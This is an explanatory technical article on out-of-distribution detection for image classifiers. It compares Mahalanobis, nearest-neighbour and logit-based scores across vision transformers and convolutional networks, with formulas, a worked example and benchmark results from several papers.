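# Why Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors of unfamiliar inputs do well on vision transformers and large pretrained models

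## How do distance-based and logit-based detectors work?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means finding inputs to a trained classifier that belong to none of the classes in its training data. A network whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles must give a photograph of a teapot one of those ten labels. A detector runs alongside the network, computes a score for each input, and rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A hospital might then send the rejected image to a radiologist, and a car might switch to a cautious fallback.

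An input that belongs to one of the training classes is in-distribution (ID), regardless of image quality. For example, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, counts a blurred photograph of a dog as ID for any classifier that has a dog class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies the definition strictly, counting an image as OOD only if no object from any training class appears anywhere in it, including the background.

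The obvious way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to look for low confidence from the classifier, but a classifier can also be confident on inputs unlike anything it was trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence in whichever digit it picked was 91%. Still, confidence was generally lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so a detector can work by ranking inputs by confidence, even where the individual probabilities mean little.

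Later detectors are either logit-based or distance-based. Logit-based detectors compute a score from the classifier's outputs, as confidence does. Distance-based detectors use the layer before the outputs and measure how far the input's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Neither type is best for every model. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) rank detectors built on the Mahalanobis distance among the most effective for ImageNet-scale classifiers, but find that they work very well on one pretrained vision transformer and poorly on others that classify just as accurately. These detectors also often do poorly on small convolutional networks trained from scratch.

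### From image to logits

An image classifier does its work in two stages. The long first stage, the backbone, turns an image $x$ into a vector $z$ of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features of the image. A ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, produces 512 of them; a SwinV2-B, a mid-sized transformer, produces 1,024. The second stage is a single linear layer. For each class $c$ it multiplies the features by a weight vector $w_c$ and adds a constant:

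$$\ell_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$$

The results are the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

and the classifier answers with the class whose logit is largest. Because $z$ comes just before this last layer, many papers speak of "penultimate" or "pre-logit" features.

The linear layer discards information. With 512 features and ten classes, the ten weight vectors span at most ten directions of the feature space, so moving $z$ along any of the other 502 does not change the logits. A detector that uses $z$ can therefore detect changes that a detector using only the logits cannot.

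Backbones come in two main designs. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Its early layers respond to small neighbourhoods, and later layers combine these into larger ones. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. It then repeatedly updates every vector with a weighted mix of all the others, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other from the first layer. The network computes the weights from the contents of the patches. Swin and DeiT, which recur in the experiments, are variants of the transformer design.

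Networks also differ in how they were trained. A network trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns only from the ID training set. A pretrained network first learns from a larger collection, such as ImageNet-21k, which has roughly 21,000 classes. It is then usually fine-tuned, which means training it for a shorter time on the ID classes, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k.

Logit-based scores require outputs for the ID classes, which a pretrained network lacks until it is fine-tuned. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) therefore had to leave out the confidence score when they tested pretrained networks without fine-tuning in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Distance-based scores can still be computed for these networks because they need only the features of the training images. Both kinds of detector use a trained network without changing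 its weights.

### How to grade a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and the input is accepted or rejected depending on the chosen threshold. Researchers mostly use two metrics to evaluate detectors.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input is scored as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose it over accuracy because accuracy is misleading when one group far outnumbers the other. For example, if 1% of the inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate.

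FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better. Setting the threshold requires only ID data, which is useful because in practice nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs the detector will receive.

FPR95 as just defined treats ID inputs as the "positive" class, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Taken literally, their false positive rate is the share of ID images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images, which is a different quantity. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

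### Three scores from the logits

The confidence score of Hendrycks and Gimpel goes by the name of maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c$$

High values mean familiar. Its weakness shows when the classes are many and some of them look alike. An ordinary photograph of a terrier may split its probability over four similar breeds and end up with a low maximum, although nothing about it is unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed to skip the softmax and take the largest logit, MaxLogit:

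$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_c \, \ell_c$$

On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, the change raised the average AUROC over five OOD sets from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two scores were nearly tied, at 90.08% and 90.22%.

The third score is Energy, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It pools all the logits instead of picking one:

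$$S_{\text{Energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

(Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity; the sign here makes high values familiar, as with the other two. The original also has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.) The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is never smaller than the largest logit, and with $C$ classes it exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log C$. Energy is therefore a smoothed MaxLogit. A line of algebra connects all three:

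$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MaxLogit}} - S_{\text{Energy}}$$

MSP depends only on the difference between MaxLogit and Energy, not on their shared level. Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged but raises both MaxLogit and Energy by 5. Liu and colleagues give an example where that level matters. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave one CIFAR-10 photograph and one SVHN photograph of a house number confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which barely distinguish them, but Energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Replacing MSP with Energy lowered that classifier's average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. On photographs of textures, however, AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

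### The Mahalanobis distance

Distance-based scores describe the cloud that the training features of each class form, and measure how far outside every cloud a new input lands. Plain Euclidean distance is a crude ruler for this. A cloud can be long in one direction and thin in another, and a step of a given length means little along the long axis and a great deal across the thin one. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) corrects for the shape. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought it to deep networks, in four steps:

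1. Run all $N$ training images through the network and average the features within each class, which gives a class mean for each class $c$ with its $N_c$ images:
$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$
2. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, pool what is left over from all classes, and compute one covariance matrix, the shared covariance:
$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$
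3. For a test image with features $z$, compute the squared distance to each class mean, corrected for the shape of the cloud:
$$\text{MD}_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$
4. Keep the smallest of these, $\text{MD}(z)=\min_c \text{MD}_c(z)$. A large value means unfamiliar.

One reason to share a covariance matrix between all classes is that each class has too few images to estimate its own reliably. The ImageNet-1k training set has about 1.2 million images, or roughly 1,200 per class. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, 1,200 points are barely enough to make the matrix invertible, whereas 1.2 million give a stable estimate.

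Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason as well. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and the common covariance $\Sigma$. Up to a constant, the log-density of $z$ under class $c$ is then $-\tfrac12\text{MD}_c(z)$, which multiplies out to

$$-\tfrac12\text{MD}_c(z) = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;-\; \tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$$

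The first two terms have the form of a logit, a weight vector times $z$ plus a constant. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. Gaussian classes with a common covariance therefore lead to a linear softmax classifier, the same kind used as the final layer of a neural network. MD still includes the cancelled term, which measures how unusual $z$ is regardless of class.

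Lee and colleagues inferred from this equivalence that, since networks with a softmax layer work well, their features may be roughly Gaussian. To support this, they classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax accuracy of a 34-layer ResNet on three datasets. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which traces the method to classical linear discriminant analysis, accepts the match as support for the assumptions. But the match is weak evidence for detection, which depends on how often ID features lie far from every mean. Classification accuracy gives almost no information about that, because it depends on which mean is closest. Müller and Hein therefore split the premise into two assumptions that can be tested on each model, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same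 covariance.

The detector behind the headline 2018 results was more elaborate than the four steps. Lee and colleagues first shifted each test image slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, then combined distances from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation samples. In their tests of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, these additions cut the FPR95 from 45.5% for plain MD on the final features to 3.6% for the full detector. MSP had an FPR95 of 67.5%. ODIN, a rival that post-processes the softmax and also shifts the input, had 13.5%, much better than plain MD. Müller and Hein note that later work uses only the final features, so the MD in recent comparisons is the plainer, weaker version.

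A change of coordinates makes the formula easier to read. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_D$, which are perpendicular directions in feature space, and eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$, which are the within-class variances along them. Ren and colleagues rewrite the distance as

$$\text{MD}_c(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d},\qquad l_d = v_d^\top(z-\mu_c)$$

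The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Each term is the input's squared deviation from the class mean along one eigenvector, divided by the variance of ID data in that direction. For a typical ID input, each term averages about 1, whether the variance in that direction is large or small, so the total over 1,024 directions is about 1,024. An OOD input that deviates in only a few directions has to stand out against the sum of all the other terms, so detection depends heavily on which eigenvectors it deviates along.

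### The relative distance, and an example in two dimensions

Ren and colleagues proposed a correction aimed at inputs that resemble the training classes in meaning, on which they had found plain MD to fail often. They fit one more Gaussian to all training features together, labels ignored, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts the distance to this global Gaussian:

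$$\text{RMD}(z) = \min_c \text{MD}_c(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

RMD is a likelihood ratio in disguise. If $p_c$ is the density of class $c$ and $p_0$ the global density, then

$$\log\frac{p_c(z)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac12\big(\text{MD}_c(z)-\text{MD}_0(z)\big) + \text{constant}$$

and the constant does not depend on the input. MD measures whether $z$ fits a class. RMD measures whether $z$ fits a class better than it fits the training data at large.

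A toy example with two features shows how much the two can differ. Two equally common classes have means $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$ and share a covariance with variance 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. The global Gaussian has mean $(3,0)$. Its variance in the first direction is $4+9=13$, where the 9 comes from the spread between the class means. Its variance in the second direction is still 0.25, because the class means don't differ there.

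The points $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ both lie at Euclidean distance 3 from the first class mean. For $(3,0)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to that mean is $3^2/4=2.25$, and by symmetry it is the same to the second. For $(0,3)$, it is $3^2/0.25=36$ to the first and 45 to the second, so MD is 36. The table also includes the first class mean, $(0,0)$, and a remote point on the first axis. Its last column gives the confidence of the softmax classifier that these two Gaussians imply.

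| Point | MD | Distance to global Gaussian | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 98.9% |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 50.0% |
| (0, 3) | 36 | 36.69 | −0.69 | 98.9% |
| (−20, 0) | 100 | 40.69 | 59.31 | 100.0% |

The point $(0,3)$ is six standard deviations from zero along the second axis, where both classes have mean zero. This deviation accounts for its entire MD. It cancels in RMD because the global Gaussian has the same small variance along that axis, so $(0,3)$ is scored as exactly as familiar as the centre of the first class. A deviation in a direction that does not separate the classes does not affect RMD.

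The two scores would even lead to opposite decisions. If ID features followed these Gaussians, the threshold that passes 95% of them would lie between 5 and 6 for MD and at about 1.7 for RMD. With these thresholds, MD accepts $(3,0)$ and rejects $(0,3)$, while RMD does the opposite. MSP agrees with RMD on both points, since the softmax is least certain at $(3,0)$, the midpoint between the classes. MSP and RMD disagree at $(-20,0)$, far beyond the first class, where MSP is at its most confident but both distances are large.

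Which behaviour is better depends on where real OOD inputs fall. An animal that looks like a cross between two training classes would fall near $(3,0)$, and an image with a property that no training class shows would fall near $(0,3)$.

### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score does without Gaussians. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on the features of each class, and the features failed it, which was their argument for a method with no assumption about the shape of the clouds. They store the features of all training images, each scaled to unit length. A test image gets the same scaling, $z^* = z/\lVert z\rVert$, and its score is the distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector:

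$$\text{kNN}(x) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance between an input's features and those of its $k$-th nearest training image, and treats a large distance as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. "Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Setting $k$ above 1 prevents a single stray training image from making every input near it look familiar.

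Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distances perform poorly without this scaling, on the raw features of a standard classifier. The squared distance between two unit-length vectors equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so after scaling, the score depends only on the direction of a feature vector. Müller and Hein later applied the same step, called ℓ2-normalization, to MD. Their method, Mahalanobis++ (MD++), scales every feature vector to unit length before computing MD.

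kNN does not divide by variance, so directions in which features vary a lot dominate the distances between neighbours. A small shift along a direction in which features vary little hardly changes the score, even when the shift is highly abnormal. The kNN and MD scores can therefore disagree on the same network. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 29.15% for kNN, 37.94% for MD, 38.02% for Energy and 57.67% for MSP. MD's results varied widely between OOD sets, with an FPR95 of 9.24% on SVHN but 83.50% on the scene photographs of Places365. The corresponding figures for kNN were 27.97% and 47.84%.

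Both distance-based scores depend on how the features of each class are distributed, which changes during training. If training continues long after the network fits its training set, the features of each class move closer to their class mean, and the class means settle at nearly equal distances from one another. Researchers call this state neural collapse. It directly affects MD because the shrinking within-class variances are the eigenvalues in the denominators of the sum.

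### The test sets, and a cleaning job

To test a detector, researchers treat one dataset as in-distribution (ID) and another as out-of-distribution (OOD). In "CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10", CIFAR-100 is the ID set. Both datasets have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. Both also show everyday things, so the OOD images are close in meaning to the ID ones, and the pair is a standard near-OOD task. When CIFAR-10 is the ID set, images of house numbers are far-OOD because they differ in both meaning and style.

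The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD has changed over the years. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD sets as those that differ from the ID set only in meaning, and far-OOD sets as those that also have an obvious change of visual domain. That rule is hard to apply to ImageNet because its 1,000 classes already cover so much of the visible world. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, and labelled the harder ones near-OOD.

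Their ImageNet suite has five sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each existing set, and the last column of the table gives the share that actually showed an ImageNet-1k object.

| Test set | Group | Images | Content | Share of ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 49,000 | 980 other ImageNet-21k classes | 41.6% |
| NINCO | near | 5,879 | 64 hand-picked classes | none, by construction |
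| iNaturalist | far | 10,000 | plant species | 2.5% |
| Textures | far | 5,640 | surfaces and patterns | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 17,632 | varied photographs | 4.9% |

Two popular older datasets outside this suite were even more contaminated: 59.5% of the sampled images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species were ID. Some of the contamination comes from overlapping classes. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1k has a class "hay". The rest comes from ID objects that happen to appear in pictures of something OOD. One photograph of a flying fox, an OOD animal, has oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class.

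Contamination limits the score any detector can reach. A perfect detector should accept the 41.6% of SSB-hard that is really ID, or 95% of it at the usual threshold, so its FPR95 would be near 40% and its AUROC near 79%. Contamination also penalises a strong network that confidently recognises the oranges and rewards a weak one that misses them. It had hidden part of the advantage of the distance-based score, MD, over MSP. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their samples and scored one vision transformer again, MD's FPR95 improved by 33.2% on Species and 26.3% on Places, compared with 25.6% and 19.6% for MSP.

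They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to fix this. They took candidate classes mostly from Species, with others from food, household and scene collections, and inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. Because nobody can remember all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they displayed a transformer's top five predictions next to each image. They removed an image if an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible, or if they could not decide. They usually report the FPR95 averaged over the 64 classes. They also added 17 "unit tests", which are sets of 400 synthetic images, such as plain black frames, that any sound detector should reject. They count an FPR95 above 10% on one of these sets as a failure.

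*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still lists all five sets of the suite among its test data, including the dirtier SSB-hard and Textures. An average over the near-OOD group therefore mixes a clean set with one in which about two in five images are not OOD.

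## On which models do distance-based scores beat logit-based scores?

On ImageNet classifiers, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) usually beats the logit-based scores. Müller and Hein tested 44 of these classifiers, and MD missed fewer OOD images than maximum softmax probability (MSP) on 41 of them. On small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, MD does about as well as MSP or worse. The kNN score is less consistent than MD on ImageNet, and it fails on some of the transformers on which MD does best.

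MD's lead is also often smaller over MaxLogit than over MSP, and it is much smaller on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones.

### From small convolutional networks to transformers

In 2018, Lee and colleagues reported strong results on small convolutional networks with their full detector, which used several layers and was tuned. The plain form of Mahalanobis distance (MD) that later researchers kept gives ordinary results on such networks.

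Pretrained transformers changed the ranking of distance-based and logit-based scores. Ren and colleagues compared a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a pretrained ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on the ID classes. Both tasks are near-OOD, and the figures are AUROC in percent.

| Network | ID set | OOD set | MD | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
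| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 99.87 | 98.82 | 99.50 |

MD comes last of the three scores on the Wide ResNet and first on the ViT. But most of the improvement has nothing to do with the choice of score. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, MSP itself gains 12 points from the change of network, and MD gains almost 20. MD's final lead over MSP is about two points. That is still worth having: MSP ranks the wrong image as more familiar in 7.7% of random ID–OOD pairs, and MD in 5.6%. (A pretrained convolutional network, BiT, gained far less on this pair.)

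Using a pretrained transformer does not guarantee that MD will work. In the same paper, Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language transformer, on two tasks without images. On CLINC, where the classes are the intents behind users' requests, MD reached an AUROC of 97.92% and MSP 96.99%. On DNA sequences, MD reached only 55.87%, barely above chance, while MSP and RMD both reached 72.0%. MD's AUROC was 77.49% early in the fine-tuning, then fell as the classifier improved.

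Müller and Hein cite *OODformer* (Koner and colleagues, 2021), a transformer-based detector, when noting that vision transformers are particularly successful at detecting unfamiliar images. But the success of these networks doesn't establish which score to compute from them.

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a range of detection methods on 26 ImageNet classifiers, using their cleaned test set, NINCO. For every classifier but one, the best method used the pre-logit features. The exception was an EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on 300 million extra images with a procedure called noisy student.

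This result is weaker evidence for distances than it sounds. The study's feature-based group includes hybrids such as ViM, which adds an Energy term to a measurement on the features. MD on a pretrained ViT was the best single detector in the study, but MD often did worse on other models, and kNN did much worse than MSP on the same ViT. Only RMD and a score based on cosines between features and class means beat MSP fairly consistently.

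### Forty-four ImageNet classifiers

Müller and Hein made the broadest comparison, averaging FPR95 over the five OpenOOD datasets for each of 44 public models. In the table below, the rows for transformers and convolutional networks are unweighted averages of their figures for individual models. The last row also includes an MLP-Mixer, which belongs to neither group.

| Design | Models | MSP | MaxLogit | kNN | MD | MD++ |
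|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 28 | 50.6 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 40.0 | 33.6 |
| Convolutional networks | 15 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 49.3 | 45.8 | 36.4 |
| All | 44 | 52.7 | 49.0 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Averaged over all 44 models, MD's FPR95 is 10.2 percentage points lower than MSP's and 6.5 points lower than MaxLogit's. MD has a lower FPR95 than MSP on 41 models, than MaxLogit on 36 and than Energy on 32. RMD's FPR95 averages 41.8% and is lower than MSP's on 43 models.

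The kNN score beats MSP on 35 models but is about even with MaxLogit, winning on 21 models, losing on 22 and tying on one. The claim that distance-based scores win on ImageNet is therefore fair for the Mahalanobis family but not for nearest neighbours.

MD++, which scales the features to unit length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, beats MSP, MaxLogit and Energy on all 44 models. This is the closest result in the literature to a general rule, but it comes from a single study with one set of test images.

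Less expectedly, MD beats MaxLogit by more on the convolutional networks (about nine points) than on the transformers (about five), even though it fails completely on one of the convolutional networks. Most of these networks are recent and accurate designs, such as EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, which borrows several ideas from transformers. They don't include the small convolutional networks used in the CIFAR experiments.

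The gap is large on ConvNeXts partly because the logit-based scores do badly there. On a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1k, MaxLogit has an FPR95 of 70.2% and Energy 90.9%, both worse than plain MSP at 61.4%. MD's 54.2% is clearly better, but still not good. Both MD and the logit-based scores do better on the transformers.

MaxLogit beats MD on eight models, and seven of those are transformers:

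- two SwinV2 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k
- two ViTs pretrained with CLIP, which matches images with their captions
- two ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k with different recipes
- a small DeiT3 trained on ImageNet-1k, where the margin is only 0.2 points
- a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss

Six of the eight models are therefore pretrained vision transformers, the kind of model on which MD is reputed to do well. That reputation comes in large part from a few ViTs trained with the augreg recipe, a combination of data augmentation and regularization that Steiner and colleagues selected. MD has an FPR95 of 25.7% on the augreg ViT-B/16 but 41.6% on SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%).

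### Near-OOD images shrink the lead

Three of the five sets in these averages are far-OOD, which helps MD. Müller and Hein give separate results for three models pretrained on ImageNet-21k. SSB-hard and NINCO are the near-OOD sets, and the figures are again FPR95 in percent.

| Model | Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | MaxLogit | 51.1 | 31.9 | 40.7 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
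| | MD | 53.8 | 30.3 | 30.4 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| SwinV2-B | MaxLogit | 52.6 | 38.6 | 47.7 | 24.6 | 13.0 |
| | MD | 81.4 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| DeiT3-B | MaxLogit | 67.2 | 55.2 | 61.9 | 41.4 | 34.3 |
| | MD | 72.8 | 52.5 | 47.0 | 21.4 | 5.5 |

MD wins on every far-OOD set for all three models, sometimes by a wide margin, but loses on SSB-hard for all three. It is slightly ahead on NINCO for two models and almost 20 points behind for SwinV2-B. The SSB-hard results deserve little weight because that set is so contaminated, but the NINCO results can't be discounted for that reason.

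The average over all 44 models confirms this. On NINCO alone, MSP lets through 58.9% of the OOD images, MaxLogit 55.2% and MD 53.8%, so MD's lead over MaxLogit shrinks from 6.5 points to 1.4. The kNN score does worse than all three, at 61.5%. RMD, which Ren and colleagues designed for near-OOD inputs, does better than MD, at 49.2%, and MD++ lets through only 42.9%.

A practitioner who expects inputs from a completely different domain therefore has a good reason to prefer plain MD to MaxLogit. For unfamiliar species among familiar animals, the two scores perform about equally well on average, but on a particular model either one can do much worse than the other.

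### Small networks and CIFAR-100

Müller and Hein ran a smaller comparison with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and six OOD sets, ranging from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits. The first five models in the table were pretrained on ImageNet. The last three are convolutional networks of the kind Lee and colleagues used. The figures are average FPR95 in percent.

| Model | MSP | MaxLogit | kNN | MD | MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
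| SwinV2-S | 47.3 | 41.0 | 36.3 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| DeiT3-S | 48.9 | 42.4 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 31.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 60.6 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 52.5 | 42.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 48.0 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 18.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | 52.2 | 37.6 | 31.9 | 25.5 | 18.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.9 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 67.7 |

On the ResNet-18, MSP, MaxLogit, kNN and MD are within four points of one another, but their ranking matters little because each misses more than three quarters of the OOD images. On the two ViTs, MD's FPR95 is roughly half that of MSP.

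MD's advantage is again less clear against MaxLogit than against MSP. MD leads MaxLogit by 12 points on the ViT-S/16 and by 5 on the ViT-B/32 and the ConvNeXt-T, but by less than one point on SwinV2-S and DeiT3-S. If these experiments had compared MD only with MSP, it would appear to have a solid advantage on every pretrained model.

On CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour (kNN) score beats both MSP and MaxLogit on all eight models and beats MD on six, so its poor results on ImageNet don't reflect a general weakness of the method.

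### Two comparisons from 2026

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested twelve transformers with ImageNet-1k as the ID set and the same five OOD sets. On average, distance-based scores beat logit-based scores by a wider margin than in Müller and Hein's results. The average FPR95 was 52.7% for MSP, 53.0% for MaxLogit, 40.1% for kNN, 37.2% for MD and 36.0% for MD++.

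MD beats both logit-based scores, MSP and MaxLogit, on all twelve models. Its margin over the better logit-based score ranges from 4.5 points on a large ViT to 21.5 points on a large DeiT3. The kNN score beats MSP on all twelve models and MaxLogit on ten. MaxLogit beats kNN on the other two, both ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

All twelve transformers here favour MD, whereas seven of the 28 in the earlier study favoured MaxLogit. The two studies selected different models, but their results also conflict for models that look alike. Both include a base-size CLIP model further trained on a 12,000-class subset of ImageNet and then on ImageNet-1k. For this model, Janiak and colleagues report an FPR95 of 51.9% for MaxLogit and 33.5% for MD, while Müller and Hein report 37.2% and 43.2%, the opposite order.

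MaxLogit requires no fitting, so differences in how the two groups estimated means and covariances cannot explain the 15-point gap between their MaxLogit results. The groups probably used different weights or prepared the images differently. A name like "CLIP ViT-B/16" is too coarse for deciding which score to trust, and testing the actual model is more useful than averaging results from related models.

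*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares convolutional networks and transformers. Its own detector, also called CORE, adds an Energy term to a measurement of the part of the features that the predicted class's logit ignores. For the simpler scores, the paper reports the following AUROC values, in percent, each averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Network | ID set | MSP | MaxLogit | kNN | MD | MD++ |
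|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 66.3 | 81.1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 78.8 | 82.2 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 82.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 79.9 | 80.4 | 44.8 | 77.2 | 84.1 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 85.0 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 87.9 | 89.3 |

Yang and colleagues write that, of all the categories they tested, feature-based methods have the largest gap between convolutional networks and transformers. The table shows a gap for both distances, but in opposite directions. MD rises from 63.6% on the ResNet-50 to 77.2% on the ViT and 87.9% on Swin. The kNN score falls from 81.5% on the ResNet-18 to 44.8% on the ViT, which is worse than chance. The largest drop is in a different category. ASH, which sets small activations to zero before recomputing the logits, falls from 80.8% on the ResNet-18 to 36.8% on the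 ViT.

Most of kNN's drop from the ResNet-18 to the ViT comes from storing too few training images. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues gave every method only about 1% of the training set, roughly 13 images per class, so any $k$ above 13 includes neighbours from other classes even for an ordinary photograph. When they stored the whole training set, the kNN score on the ViT rose from 44.8% to 77.8%, which reduced the drop from nearly 37 points to less than 4. kNN still scored below MSP on that ViT, so the weakness is real but modest.

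kNN also doesn't improve steadily with more data. With 10% of the images, it fell to 37.0% on the ViT and from 83.6% to 71.4% on Swin, then rose to 85.9% on Swin with the full set. Yang and colleagues attribute this to hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few stored points to become the nearest neighbours of many others.

Yang and colleagues found that MD lost to both MSP and MaxLogit on their ViT and beat both on Swin. Müller and Hein found that MD beat both on their augreg ViT-B/16 and lost, at least to MaxLogit, on their pretrained SwinV2-B. Yang and colleagues identify their ViT only as the ViT-B/16 from timm, a public library of models, and several sets of weights fit that description. The choice of weights matters a great deal. Müller and Hein tested two ViT-B/16 models, labelled "augreg" and "augreg2", and MD had an FPR95 of 25.7% on one and 54.2% on the other.

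### Models that break the pattern

The augreg ViTs are the clearest case in which MD beats MSP but kNN does not. On the ViT-B/16, MD has an FPR95 of 25.7%, the best of all the methods Müller and Hein tried, while MSP has 46.5% and kNN 54.3%. On the larger ViT-L/16, MD has 21.0%, MSP 40.2% and kNN 50.6%. Five of the nine models on which kNN loses to MSP are augreg ViTs.

The Mahalanobis and kNN scores use the same features on these models, so the features contain the information needed to separate ID from OOD images, but kNN, which does not divide by the variance in each direction, does not capture it. This result may not extend to all ViTs with ImageNet-21k pretraining, since Janiak and colleagues found kNN ahead of MSP on theirs, 47.7% to 53.7%.

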